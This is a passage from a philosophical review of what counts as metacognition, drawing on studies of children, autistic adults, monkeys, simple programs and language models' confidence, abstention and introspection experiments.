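In other experiments, children's behaviour is accurate but their reports are not. In one that Proust describes, children of three and a half learned which object went with which animal, had to pick the right object from four, and then rated their confidence on a scale of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had remembered. Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children’s Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, found a similar gap when three- and four-year-olds had to decide whether to tell someone what was in a box. The children tended to take their own ignorance into account when deciding, but overestimated their knowledge when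 asked about it directly.

Whether young children judge their own knowledge correctly depends on what they have seen. In *Escape from Metaignorance*, Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012) tested 92 children aged three to seven. Even the three-year-olds judged correctly whether they knew what was in a box if they had seen the object or had no idea what it could be. But when children saw two objects and the experimenter then put one of them in the box without showing which, only those older than five judged correctly that they didn't know. Younger children tended to say they knew, perhaps because a possible answer came to mind so easily.

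A three-year-old has some grasp of knowledge and ignorance but makes mistakes about them that an adult would not. Children also begin to signal ignorance before they say much about it. *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems* describes a study of 64 American children in which a fifth had turned up their palms to signal ignorance by 22 months. *Kids as young as two can judge the reliability of their own word knowledge* (Young, 2022) reports eye-tracking evidence that two-year-olds have some sense of which words they know.

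If metacognition requires a full concept of knowledge, it begins at about five or six, and none of these younger children has it. If a partial grasp is enough, some of them might have it, but probably not the infants who searched for toys. Defenders of the strict view can say that infants only notice that something is missing. Helming, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2024) note that toddlers in several such studies may recognise that they lack information, but haven't formed a belief and then considered that it might be wrong. Carruthers's account of curiosity would predict that children notice such gaps.

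Carruthers and Perner don't exclude exactly the same children. Carruthers thinks that infants can already attribute simple mental states to others, so he can allow that they might attribute some to themselves. But he denies that asking for help or declining a trial shows that they do.

The strict view also excludes the adjustments adults make after errors they haven't noticed. For example, a typist might hit the wrong key and type the next letter more slowly without realising that anything went wrong. She has the concept of a mistake but isn't applying it to this one, so on the strict view her slowing down is not metacognition, even though it follows her own error and may prevent another.

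### Testing whether the exclusion is right

Defenders of the strict view can accept all these exclusions. If infants, monkeys and the typist are only responding to risks, questions and mismatches, their behaviour is first-order and a correct criterion should exclude it. But defenders need evidence that the behaviour is first-order, since otherwise the same reply could be used to defend any criterion against the charge of being too strict.

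Carruthers proposed testing autistic people, who often find it hard to work out what others are thinking. If people know their own minds through mindreading, autistic people should also judge their own confidence less accurately. But if opting out is only a response to risk, they should do it as well as anyone else.

Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and colleagues (2019) tested this prediction with 21 autistic adults and 22 adults without autism in *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading*. Participants chose the longer of two lines, or whichever of two patches had more dots. In the opt-out version, a correct answer won 10 pence, a wrong one lost 10 pence, and clicking an arrow skipped the trial. In the explicit version, participants had to answer and then say whether they were confident.

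Both groups skipped harder trials than the ones they took, and there was no significant difference in how well they did this. The autistic group was significantly worse at judging its own confidence. The score for confidence was

*G* = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*),

where *a* is the number of correct answers given with confidence, *b* the wrong answers given with confidence, *c* the correct answers given without it, and *d* the wrong answers given without it. A person with *a* = 36, *b* = 9, *c* = 6 and *d* = 9 scores (324 − 54)/(324 + 54), or about 0.71. Someone whose confidence has nothing to do with being right scores about zero.

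People who were good at judging their confidence were not noticeably better at opting out (the correlation was 0.12, not significant). Scores on mindreading tests predicted 14 per cent of the variation in the confidence scores but less than 1 per cent of the variation in opting out. Nicholson and colleagues conclude that opting out doesn't require people to represent their own uncertainty.

With 43 people, the correlation of 0.12 between opting out and explicit confidence is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.19 and 0.40. The data therefore can't rule out a link as strong as the one between mindreading and explicit confidence, a correlation of about 0.38 that the researchers count as evidence of a shared ability.

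The rewards also gave people little reason to opt out. By the formula for the opt-out threshold, skipping a trial had a higher expected reward only if the chance of being right was below (0 + 10)/(10 + 10), or 0.5, which is the chance of being right by blind guessing. On average, the autistic participants skipped about 4 of the 60 trials and the others about 8. A score based on so few skipped trials is noisy, which weakens its correlation with other measures. The opt-out score also measured whether people skipped trials with similar lines, while the confidence score measured whether they could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

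### Bets and voices

A later set of experiments, reported in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020), used the same kind of score for both tasks. Participants chose the lighter or the denser of two patches. In the betting version, they then clicked on a triangle to win 30 points if they had been right and lose 30 if they had been wrong, or on a circle to win or lose 10. In the explicit version, they answered "yes" or "no" to the question "Are you confident?", with the same points at stake.

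The researchers first compared 25 autistic children and teenagers with 25 neurotypical ones. They then tested 160 neurotypical adults, half of whom had to listen to short recorded phrases at the same time and choose the word that best described the speaker's state of mind. If explicit confidence depends on mindreading, this second task should interfere with it. Another 62 adults had to say only whether each speaker was male or female, which should interfere much less. Half of these adults heard actors read the sentences with the words in reverse order and no expression, to reveal as little as possible about anyone's state of mind.

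The table gives the average scores. A score of 1 means a person's bets or confidence judgements separate right answers from wrong ones as well as expected from their performance on the task. A score of 0 means the bets or judgements don't separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

| Participants | Explicit confidence | Betting |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children and teenagers | 0.51 | 1.04 |
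| Neurotypical children and teenagers | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Adults doing one task | 1.52 | 1.33 |
| Adults also judging states of mind | 0.02 | 1.08 |
| Adults also judging sex, normal sentences | 1.02 | not tested |
| Adults also judging sex, reversed sentences | 1.73 | not tested |

Explicit confidence judgments were much worse in the autistic group and in the adults who were judging mental states, but betting was not significantly worse in either group. The strict view predicts this pattern, which is stronger evidence than the autism results alone because the adults had no difficulty with mindreading until the experimenters gave them another task that required it.

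The averages are less decisive than they look because individual scores varied enormously. The average of 0.02 had a standard deviation of almost 4. A Bayes factor measures how many times more likely the data are if two groups differ than if they don't. When Nicholson and colleagues compared adults judging states of mind with adults judging sex from normal sentences, the factor was only 1.41, which is very little evidence either way. For the effect on betting it was 0.39, which favours no difference but isn't below the 0.33 that they treat as firm evidence. They also acknowledge that judging states of mind may be harder than judging sex, so the extra effort, rather than mindreading, might have disrupted people's confidence.

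The bets have the same weakness as the option to skip. On average the triangle earns 30 × (2*p* − 1) points and the circle 10 × (2*p* − 1), so the triangle is better whenever *p* is above 0.5. Someone who has picked the patch that seems more likely to be right should therefore choose the triangle, unless she realises that she has just made a mistake. Choosing the circle may reflect caution as much as doubt. Asking "Are you confident?" at least makes the purpose of the buttons clear.

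Results from another betting experiment are mixed. In *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019) found that autistic adults bet on their answers as accurately as a matched group, though they took longer. But among students and the general public, people with more autistic traits bet less accurately, and mindreading was related to how quickly people placed their bets. Carpenter and colleagues take this as evidence that mindreading and metacognition are linked. If so, betting may depend on mindreading more than the strict view allows.

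### Two abilities or one

If larger studies confirmed the whole pattern, they would show that opting out and explicit confidence use different resources, but not that opting out is first-order. Proust has always held that procedural and analytic metacognition are separate, so she expects a person's performance on one to differ from their performance on the other. She cites an experiment in which three-year-olds' success at opting out did not correlate with their success on tests of understanding other people's false beliefs. Nicholson and colleagues see a similar result in adults as evidence against implicit metacognition, while Proust sees it as evidence that implicit metacognition doesn't need mindreading.

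Carruthers and Williams reply that there is now little reason to believe in a second, separate kind of metacognition, and that anyone who does must stop treating monkeys' abilities as a first step towards human self-awareness. This is a real problem for researchers who study monkeys for that reason, but it matters less to those who only want to know whether monkeys monitor their own cognition. In a later paper, Nicholson and colleagues concede that metacognition might divide into several abilities.

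Researchers could make progress by comparing implicit tasks with each other. If people who opt out accurately also bet accurately, even after allowing for their skill at the task and their attitude to risk, that would suggest a procedural ability that ordinary decision-making doesn't explain. If they don't, Proust's hypothesis would look weaker.

Couchman and colleagues offer a different argument for the metacognitive reading. People behave much like macaques in opt-out tests, and when asked why they skipped a trial, they say they were uncertain. Nicholson and colleagues accept that people skip trials because they are uncertain. But they deny that people's explanations show they were *aware* of their uncertainty at the time, since people are good at explaining their behaviour afterwards and poor at knowing which mental state caused it. This weakens the argument, though it doesn't show that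 people were unaware.

In a 2009 commentary on Carruthers, Cameron Buckner and colleagues argue that he applies his scepticism unevenly, because if he doubts that self-monitoring requires representing mental states, he should be equally doubtful about mindreading. Research on infants illustrates their point. Carruthers cites studies in which infants seem to expect people to act on false beliefs. Helming and colleagues note that in studies that rely on where infants look, the infants may only expect people to search where they last saw an object. This would explain away infants' mindreading just as the risk account explains away monkeys' metacognition.

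Carruthers can reply, much as Perner and Dienes do, that if procedural metacognition counts as metacognition, the control of movement and the combination of the senses must count too. Proust answers that these processes are automatic. In procedural metacognition, unconscious cues produce a conscious feeling, such as doubt, which the whole person or animal can act on or ignore. A person combining sight and touch cannot choose how much weight to give each.

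This separates doubt from the control of movement, and it excludes simple programs if they have no conscious feelings. But it also seems to exclude the typist, who slowed down without feeling that she had made a mistake. For animals, the question becomes whether they consciously feel uncertain, rather than whether they monitor themselves. Proust argues that they probably do feel uncertain, because the brain areas involved are similar in humans, monkeys and rats, but conscious feeling is harder to test for than opting out.

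### When is a label a concept?

The strict view seems to have an easy answer to the triviality objection, because the noise-classifying program has no concept of knowledge. But a programmer can give it something that looks like one. Suppose a program plays the game that Rohwer and colleagues gave to children, and keeps a list of the objects that might be in the box. It then needs only this:

```
i_know = len(possible_objects) == 1
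```

If the program has seen one toy go in, the list has one entry and `i_know` is true. If it has seen two toys but not which one went in, the list has two entries and `i_know` is false. If it has seen nothing, the list contains every toy it has recorded, and `i_know` is false. The program is right in all three cases, which children manage only after the age of five.

Few people would say that the program has the concept of knowledge. The programmer could rename the variable to `x` without changing anything the program does, so the original name's resemblance to an English phrase is irrelevant. Defenders of the strict view need to explain what else a concept requires.

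Carruthers's theory suggests that the same concept should apply to oneself and to others. This requirement is reasonable, but a program could meet it with another line that keeps a second list for another player and sets `she_knows` in the same way. The experiment on assertiveness suggests that someone with the concept should be able to discount a misleading feeling. A program could do that too by ignoring its confidence signal whenever it receives a message that the signal is unreliable.

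A more demanding requirement is that the system use the label in many kinds of reasoning. Someone who understands knowledge can work out that a person who wasn't looking when a toy was hidden won't know where it is, that a person who knows can tell others, that someone who knows may pretend not to, and that nobody can know something false. A program could contain rules for each of these, but one that applied them sensibly in new situations would be hard to build and would no longer be simple. This requirement is probably the strict view's best defence against the triviality objection.

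It makes the other charge harder to answer, however, because young children can't do all of this either. A three-year-old can tell complete ignorance from knowledge and may hold back from telling others when she is ignorant, but she thinks she knows what is in the box when she has only seen two things that might be in it. Defenders of the strict view must say whether she has a poor grasp of the concept of knowledge or none. If a poor grasp is enough, a program with a handful of rules comes close to meeting the requirement. If it isn't, a four-year-old who correctly says "I don't know" about a box whose contents she has never seen may not have metacognition.

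Carruthers and Williams's looser definition doesn't require concepts, so it avoids this problem, but it also loses the best way to exclude simple programs. A person can think about a bear while seeing it only as a dark shape. Similarly, the noise-classifying program's tally might be about the program's own reliability even though nothing in the program classifies it as reliability. Carruthers and Williams could deny that the tally represents anything about the program, but they would need a theory of representation to explain why, just as Shea and colleagues do.

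## Combining several criteria

Someone who accepts that every restriction fails by itself can still reply that metacognition requires several conditions at once. Similarly, a doctor wouldn't diagnose measles from a fever alone, but a fever, a cough and a spreading rash together make it likely.

When a rule requires several conditions together, adding a condition may exclude more simple systems, but it can't bring back an infant or animal that another condition has excluded. Such a rule therefore works only if every condition admits all the protected cases and every simple system fails at least one condition. An individual condition can be permissive if the others exclude the simple systems it admits. If rats and 20-month-olds are protected cases, the rule can't require concepts of mental states.

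### Five cases and four conditions

The table applies four of the conditions above to two programs and three protected cases. It leaves out control because all five meet it in its weaker form. "Unclear" means the experiments don't settle whether the condition is met.

| Case | Represents its own state | Uses internal evidence | Transfers to new tasks | Applies concepts of mental states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
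| Noise-classifying program | yes | unclear | no | no |
| Two-copy program | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Monkey in Hampton's memory test | unclear | yes | unclear | no |
| 20-month-old looking for a toy | unclear | yes | unclear | no |
| Typist who slows after an unnoticed error | yes | yes | unclear | no |

The two-copy program gets its first "yes" because its programmer put in the comparison to detect damaged memories. On the teleosemantic account, that purpose is enough for the result to represent whether the memory is intact.

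Requiring all four conditions excludes everything in the table. If the last condition is dropped, the two-copy program passes, but the noise-classifying program still fails. The monkey, the infant and the typist then pass only if every "unclear" turns out to be a "yes".

A rule that requires most of the conditions can do better in principle. Suppose infants failed only transfer, rats failed only representation, and every simple system failed two of the first three conditions. Requiring all three would exclude the infants and the rats, but requiring any two would include both and still exclude the simple systems.

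The problem with the rule is its assumption about simple systems. A single program with two of the three properties is a counterexample, and its programmer can choose the two that are easiest to build. The two-copy program already has all three.

Giving the conditions different weights doesn't help either. The two-copy program has every property in the table that any protected case has, even if we count each "unclear" as a "yes". So any rule that admits a protected case also admits the program, unless the rule counts an extra property against a system. Such a rule might deny that a child monitors her memory on the grounds that she can do it in several tasks. A defender therefore needs a further condition that the protected cases meet and the two-copy program doesn't.

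### One memory with many uses

Shea and Heyes (2009), in *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness*, propose a combination of this kind. They ask what sort of metamemory would be good evidence that an animal consciously remembers something. Their condition carries similar risks, since unconscious systems might meet it, or only humans might.

Shea and Heyes think Hampton's monkey probably represented its own memory, partly because it seems natural to say that the monkey makes a mistake if it takes the test after forgetting the picture, or declines when it remembers. But they consider this weak evidence of consciousness, because a computer that tracks its own memory registers also has metarepresentations.

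They therefore also require flexibility. The animal must represent that it has a memory of something it perceived, and it must be able to form that representation in a variety of situations and use it to control a range of actions. They decide against requiring thoughts with a sentence-like structure, because researchers could hardly test for these in animals without language.

An experiment described by Shea and Heyes shows how information can be available for one action but not for another. Cowey and Stoerig tested monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain. When the monkeys had to touch a light to get food, they found lights in the affected half of their vision almost perfectly. But when they could instead touch a box they had learned to touch when there was no light, they touched the box on 92 to 98 per cent of the trials with a light in that half, although either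 response would have earned a reward.

Shea and Heyes propose two kinds of transfer test. In the first, a monkey that has learned to decline memory tests after long delays gets some trials with a short delay but only a brief look at the picture. If it is tracking its memory, it should decline these trials more often than trials with a longer look. The experimenters reward every answer, so the monkey can't learn during the test that brief pictures lead to failure. It might have learned this earlier in life, so Shea and Heyes also suggest altering the memory directly with chemicals or electrical stimulation. The second kind of test changes the actions required. For example, the monkey might have to pull a lever to decline, or choose the picture it did *not* see.

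The two-copy program should pass the first kind of test, because its copies will tend to disagree whether a long delay or a brief look has spoiled them. It needs only a small addition to pass the second:

```
intact = copy_1 == copy_2
action = best_action(task, intact)
reward = do(action)
value[task, intact, action] += 0.1 * (reward - value[task, intact, action])
```

Here `best_action` picks the action with the highest stored value, apart from an occasional random choice. The last line is the learning rule for prediction errors. In each new task, the program learns which action to take depending on whether its memory is intact, such as pulling a lever, asking for a hint or placing a small bet. It never has to relearn how to tell whether its memory is intact. Shea and Heyes allow monkeys time to learn the new responses too.

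They could reply that their condition is meant only as evidence about animals, and that they expect a full account to add conditions about the brain. They also say that researchers would first have to check whether people meet the condition only when conscious. These are good reasons not to conclude that the program is conscious, but their condition would still be too permissive as a criterion for metacognition.

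A combined test would also be too strict. The typist's error signal slows her next keystroke, but she can't use it to bet that she mistyped the word or to ask someone to check the word. Excluding her is right for a test of consciousness, because she isn't conscious of the error, but a test of metacognition should include her. Monkeys may do better, since Shea and Heyes find it very plausible that they would pass both kinds of transfer test.

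At the end of the paper, Shea and Heyes wonder whether their combination needs both parts. If a memory can guide many different actions, that flexibility might be good evidence of consciousness even without a metarepresentation. The same doubt applies to any list of conditions, because one of them may provide all the evidence. To find out, researchers would have to look for systems that meet one condition but not the others.

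### Separate programs on one laptop

A list of conditions specifies what a system must have, but not how its parts must be related. Someone could install the noise-classifying program, the two-copy program and the program with the variable `i_know` on one laptop. The laptop would estimate its chance of being right, check its own memory and label its own knowledge, but none of the programs would affect the others. If none of them has metacognition, it is hard to see how installing them together could produce it. Adding more conditions wouldn't solve this, because someone could meet them by installing more programs.

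Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, built something similar out of language models. For each of ten models, they trained an add-on, made of a small set of extra weights and a simple readout, to predict how likely the original model was to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The add-on's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the estimates the original models gave when asked. But a model with the extra weights could no longer answer the questions, so one version of the model answers while another predicts how well it will do. It is unclear whether the pair is one system that monitors itself or two systems, one monitoring the other.

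The add-on also learned something narrower than its score suggests. On questions close to its training data, its predictions followed the model's accuracy. On more distant ones, they followed the model's consistency, meaning how strongly it favours one answer, right or wrong. With *M* options and probabilities *p*ᵢ, Yax and colleagues define this as

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

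Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88. An add-on that tracks consistency will miss confident mistakes of this kind.

The obvious reply to the laptop example is that the parts must be integrated. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) suggest how to test for this in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. They distinguish having a component from using it well, since an agent with a large memory may still fail to reconcile new information with what it has stored. Their test for coordinating several sources compares an agent's performance using all of them with its performance using each one alone. If an agent gets 60 per cent right from text and 50 per cent from images, a score of 80 per cent from both shows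 that it combines them, while a score of 60 per cent gives no sign that it does. The programs on the laptop would fail, because deleting one makes no difference to how well the others work.

But a simple system can pass this test too. A program of only a few lines that weights sight and touch by their reliability does better than it would with either sense alone. The four-line addition to the two-copy program also connects the program's memory check to both choice and learning.

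Integration can't mean that every part depends on every other part either. *Knowing Ourselves Together* cites experiments in which inactivating part of the prefrontal cortex of rodents and monkeys changed how well they judged their own performance without changing the performance itself. According to the paper, this suggests a second-order computation, though perhaps an automatic one learned by simple reinforcement. But one would also expect researchers to be able to switch off a bolted-on module without affecting the task. A defender of integration therefore has to explain what makes the animal's monitor part of a whole, perhaps by appealing to a single model the animal has of itself.

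### Do language models lack metacognition entirely?

Language models are an unusual test because they are complex, with billions of adjustable weights and a wide range of abilities, but nobody can assume in advance that they have metacognition. A criterion could therefore count them as metacognitive or exclude them without being refuted. Applying it to them can still show what it detects.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, claim that language models "lack metacognition entirely". They argue that nothing in the models monitors uncertainty or error, that "I'm not sure" is only words, and that the models must produce an output even when they should suspend judgement. The last point is weak because "I don't know" is also an output, just as touching the flag that cancels a test is a response.

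The experiments in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* conflict with the other points. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and got 63.7 per cent right. When the researchers added an option to abstain, it abstained on 56.6 per cent and got 69.1 per cent of the rest right. Its confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty did. The researchers also directly changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, to lower or raise its confidence. It abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they tried, and on 7 per cent when they raised it.

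The result for Gemma is not decisive. The researchers chose the direction to push in by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which it preferred one only weakly. Pushing in that direction may only have made answering stronger relative to abstaining, which is how the fading-memory model explains the monkeys' behavior. However, the confidence that models expressed in words also helped predict when they would abstain, even after accounting for the probabilities of their answers, and this is harder to explain as a competition between responses.

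These results are strong evidence that language models have some metacognition, if metacognition means monitoring or controlling one's own cognitive processes. If it also requires a separate process that represents the process being monitored or controlled, the results don't settle the question.

### Delegating a question and changing an answer

Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* uses two games to test models without relying on what they say about themselves. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, trying to get as many right as possible for the team. If the teammate is right 70 per cent of the time, the model should delegate whenever its own chance of being right is below 70 per cent.

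Ackerman tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on scientific and factual questions, in multiple-choice and short-answer form. The analysis controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length. Models tended to keep the questions they had got right in an earlier test, but the correlation was never above 0.3. A more sensitive measure, based on how evenly a model spread its probability over the possible answers, gave correlations of up to nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better.

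Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team score higher than the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. The other models failed partly because of poor monitoring and partly because they delegated badly. OpenAI's models were nearly always too reluctant to delegate, and several models delegated factual questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, even though they were better than average at them.

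The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can tell what answer it would give. The model sees a question from the earlier test and a message that its previous answer was wrong, which may not be true. It must then choose a different answer without seeing the previous one. For comparison, Ackerman also told models that their answer had been lost and asked them to choose again. If a model changes its answer 20 per cent of the time after that neutral message and 60 per cent of the time in the game, it has achieved (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), or half, of the possible improvement. The best models achieved about half.

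A model could also change its answers more often by guessing, by picking implausible options or by becoming more erratic. A model that anticipates its first answer and avoids it should tend to switch to its second choice, and its answers shouldn't become more random. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that none of the other strategies could explain. The pattern of success also differed between the two games, which suggests that judging one's chance of being right and anticipating one's answer are separate skills.

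### Confidence scores and the choice of cut-off

A model that is better at a task will usually seem better at judging its own answers too, because it has more information to base its confidence on. Servajean and Servajean correct for this by calculating how good at the task an ideal judge would have to be to produce the model's confidence ratings, then dividing that by how good the model actually is. If the first figure is 1.5 and the second is 2, the ratio is 0.75, so the ratings use only part of the available information. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks, including detecting whether someone had deleted "the" from a sentence. The ratio was always between 0.5 and 1. All three models also became more cautious about giving an answer when the prompt described giving it wrongly as risky.

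Even a perfect ratio of 1 would not be evidence of a second process, because a system that computed its confidence directly from the evidence for its answer, without losing any information, would also score 1.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 questions in six areas. In five of the areas, a model could keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91 to 99 per cent of its answers, although nearly all were right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most selective, withdrawing wrong answers 39.4 percentage points more often than right ones. But this gap ranged from 8 points in one area to 93 in another, so Sonnet might fail a strict requirement that the ability transfer between areas.

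In the sixth area, models could ask for a hint or decline before answering, and Sonnet answered 98.6 per cent of questions directly. Cacioli concludes that Sonnet monitors its answers but doesn't regulate them in advance. A rule that required both abilities would exclude it. However, a correct direct answer earned full credit, while using a hint earned half and declining earned a quarter, so answering directly was the better choice whenever the chance of being right was above 0.5. Sonnet earned 91 per cent of the possible credit, so it probably had little reason to ask for a hint or decline. A flaw in one test can change the overall verdict when researchers combine several.

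The verdict can also depend on where researchers set the cut-offs. Cacioli uses fixed cut-offs to sort 20 models into confident, withdrawing and selective groups, and moving these cut-offs by five percentage points changes the classification of nine or ten models. A rule that requires a model to meet most of several criteria needs a cut-off for each criterion and a decision about how many are enough.

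### Access that outsiders lack

Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that isn't available to anyone else. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) doesn't require it for introspection. A model's report need only give insight into the model's workings and be based on its internal activity at the time. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter definition, under which the model must use a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

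When asked to judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choice is, models relied mostly on the style of their writing. They tended to report a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. They were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models.

Other results are more favourable. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. But the first model might do this by running through the same computation it would use to answer, without representing anything about itself.

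*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) therefore requires both privileged access and a second-order representation of the model's own processing. It applies the two conditions to an experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), in which researchers added a concept to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Some Claude models detected the injection fairly often and rarely gave false alarms.

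Singh and colleagues repeated this with other models and added trials without an injection, in which they instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed the original test often reported an injected thought on these trials too. Even when the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, they couldn't reliably tell manipulated text from an injected thought. They may have detected only that something was unusual.

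The two conditions would exclude some simple systems but not all. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity gets too large has privileged access, but Singh and colleagues think it lacks the second-order part. They compare that part to a program's ability to obtain descriptions of its own stored values and act on them. Many ordinary programming languages make this easy, so a short program with a private memory could meet both conditions. Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by presenting the conditions only as necessary.

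A result from November 2026 suggests that privileged access can be very easy to build. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues gave the model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its internal processing of one, and asked it which one. The finished model was right 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity was right 99.1 per cent of the time. Early in training, the classifier scored 98.3 per cent, while the model itself was still at chance. Even before training, when the model's weights were random, the classifier scored 37.2 per cent.

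So even an untrained network contains some evidence of what has happened inside it, and training teaches the model to report it. How well the model does this also depends on where the researchers intervene. When they altered the processing a few layers later, the fully trained model's score fell to 37.7 per cent.

Control of internal states seems harder. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) had four models repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and gave them a score after each repetition. The researchers didn't tell the models that the score depended on their internal activity, such as how positive it was. To raise the score, a model had to change its activity without changing its words. Some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent. In one set of tests, the activity drifted in the same direction whether the researchers rewarded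 that direction, rewarded the opposite one or gave random scores.

A state can also affect a model's behaviour without the model reporting it, as with the typist. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a pain state that changed a model's behaviour, and they could train the model to name that state without error. Without such training, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control conditions, except in one case where the excess was 2.2 percentage points. Training doesn't fully solve the problem, because *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) finds that ordinary training can produce reports that don't depend on the state they are supposed to describe.

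*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. A rule that required accurate reports of one's own processing would also exclude much of what adults say about themselves, since they are often wrong about the causes of their choices.

Language models and infants have almost opposite strengths. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.7 per cent on Cacioli's questions about social understanding, which include some about false beliefs, so it can reason about what people know and believe in ways a three-year-old can't. But it is often doubtful whether a model's reports about itself depend on its own states. An infant who asks for help finding a toy seems to be guided by the state of her memory, but she can't describe it. A rule that counts criteria could give the model and the infant the same total for entirely different reasons. Upreti and colleagues keep their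 five scores separate because a total would hide such differences.

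## Recognising kinds and degrees of metacognition

A single verdict on whether a system has metacognition may hide as much as a total score does. If so, the dilemma rests on the mistaken assumption that one line separates systems with metacognition from those without it.

The assumption could be mistaken in two ways. "Metacognition" might name several distinct abilities, as "jade" names two different minerals. Or it might name one ability that comes in degrees, as heat does.

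Distinct kinds offer a neat way out. The dilemma arises because a single criterion has to admit every protected case in *P* and exclude every simple system in *T*. With an undemanding kind *K*₁ and a demanding kind *K*₂, each kind has to meet only one of these requirements:

*P* ⊆ *K*₁ and *K*₂ ∩ *T* = ∅.

On this view, infants, rats and the typist have the undemanding kind of metacognition. The noise-classifying program may have it too, but that isn't a problem if only the demanding kind, which the program lacks, involves self-awareness.

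This is consistent, but anyone could reconcile a criterion that is too permissive with one that is too strict by saying that they pick out two kinds of metacognition. A defender therefore needs independent reasons to think that both kinds exist and that both are metacognition.

### Two people and one rabbit

Shea and colleagues start from a common distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic and runs many processes at once, and System 2 thinking, which is slow, handles one problem at a time and relies on limited working memory. System 1 metacognition meets their narrow definition because it uses representations of the system's own processing, though these need not be conscious. The typist has it, and they think many animals do too. System 2 metacognition makes such representations conscious and reportable, and is probably unique to humans.

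If System 1 can already monitor and control thinking, it is unclear what System 2 adds. Shea and colleagues suggest that System 2 lets people control a shared task. Ordinary learning can identify which signals of reliability within one person's head are worth using, but it has no direct access to the signals in someone else's. When two people hunt a rabbit together, one has to tell the other how good his view of it is.

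In a simple model, two people judge more accurately together if they share their confidence. Suppose they must say which of two patterns has more contrast. Each forms an impression of the difference, with some random error, and reports a confidence equal to the size of that impression divided by the typical size of the error. They add the two figures, counting confidence in the first pattern as positive and in the second as negative, and choose the first pattern if the total is positive and the second if it is negative. If the true difference is as large as each person's typical error, each is right 84 per cent of the time alone, and they are right 92 per cent of the time together.

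If the second person's errors are four times as large, however, she is right only 60 per cent of the time and the pair is right 81 per cent of the time, which is worse than the first person would do alone. Fleming and colleagues describe the same pattern in experiments, where collaboration helped pairs with similar eyesight and harmed badly matched ones. The harm was smaller when people marked their confidence on a visual scale instead of talking.

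The best rule would divide each impression by the square of its typical error, as in combining sight and touch. This would get the mismatched pair to 85 per cent. A brain may be able to apply that rule to its own senses, but the two people can use only what they tell each other.

Shea and colleagues distinguish the modest claim that System 2 metacognition helps people coordinate from the bolder claim that it evolved for this purpose. On the bolder claim, a student studying alone who uses it to decide when to close her textbook is benefiting from a side effect. They say the evidence is limited so far. They predict, among other things, that preventing partners in a new joint task from talking about how reliable their impressions are should make them do worse in a way that preventing them from talking about the task itself would not.

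They also propose a test for animals. In an ordinary betting task, a feeling of confidence might trigger reward-seeking automatically, without the animal having learned what the feeling means. Experimenters could therefore reverse the rewards, so that seeking the reward succeeds only after decisions that are probably wrong. An animal with System 2 metacognition should be able to learn the reversed rule.

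Unfortunately, the two-copy program should also pass this test once it has the four-line addition that learns which action to take. It would try both bets and learn that the large one is rewarded when its copies disagree. The test may still be informative about monkeys, but passing it isn't enough for the demanding kind of metacognition, which must include the working memory and capacity for report that Shea and colleagues associate with System 2. Infants and rats may lack these, which is acceptable because they need only the undemanding kind.

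### A cat and a mechanical toy

In 2022, Carruthers and Williams drew a different distinction, between model-based metacognition, which uses at least a simplified model of the thinker's own mind, and model-free metacognition, which represents some mental state or process of the thinker's without such a model. They think the usual tests give no evidence that animals have even a simple model-based form, because opting out and betting seem to share no resources with people's explicit judgements of confidence.

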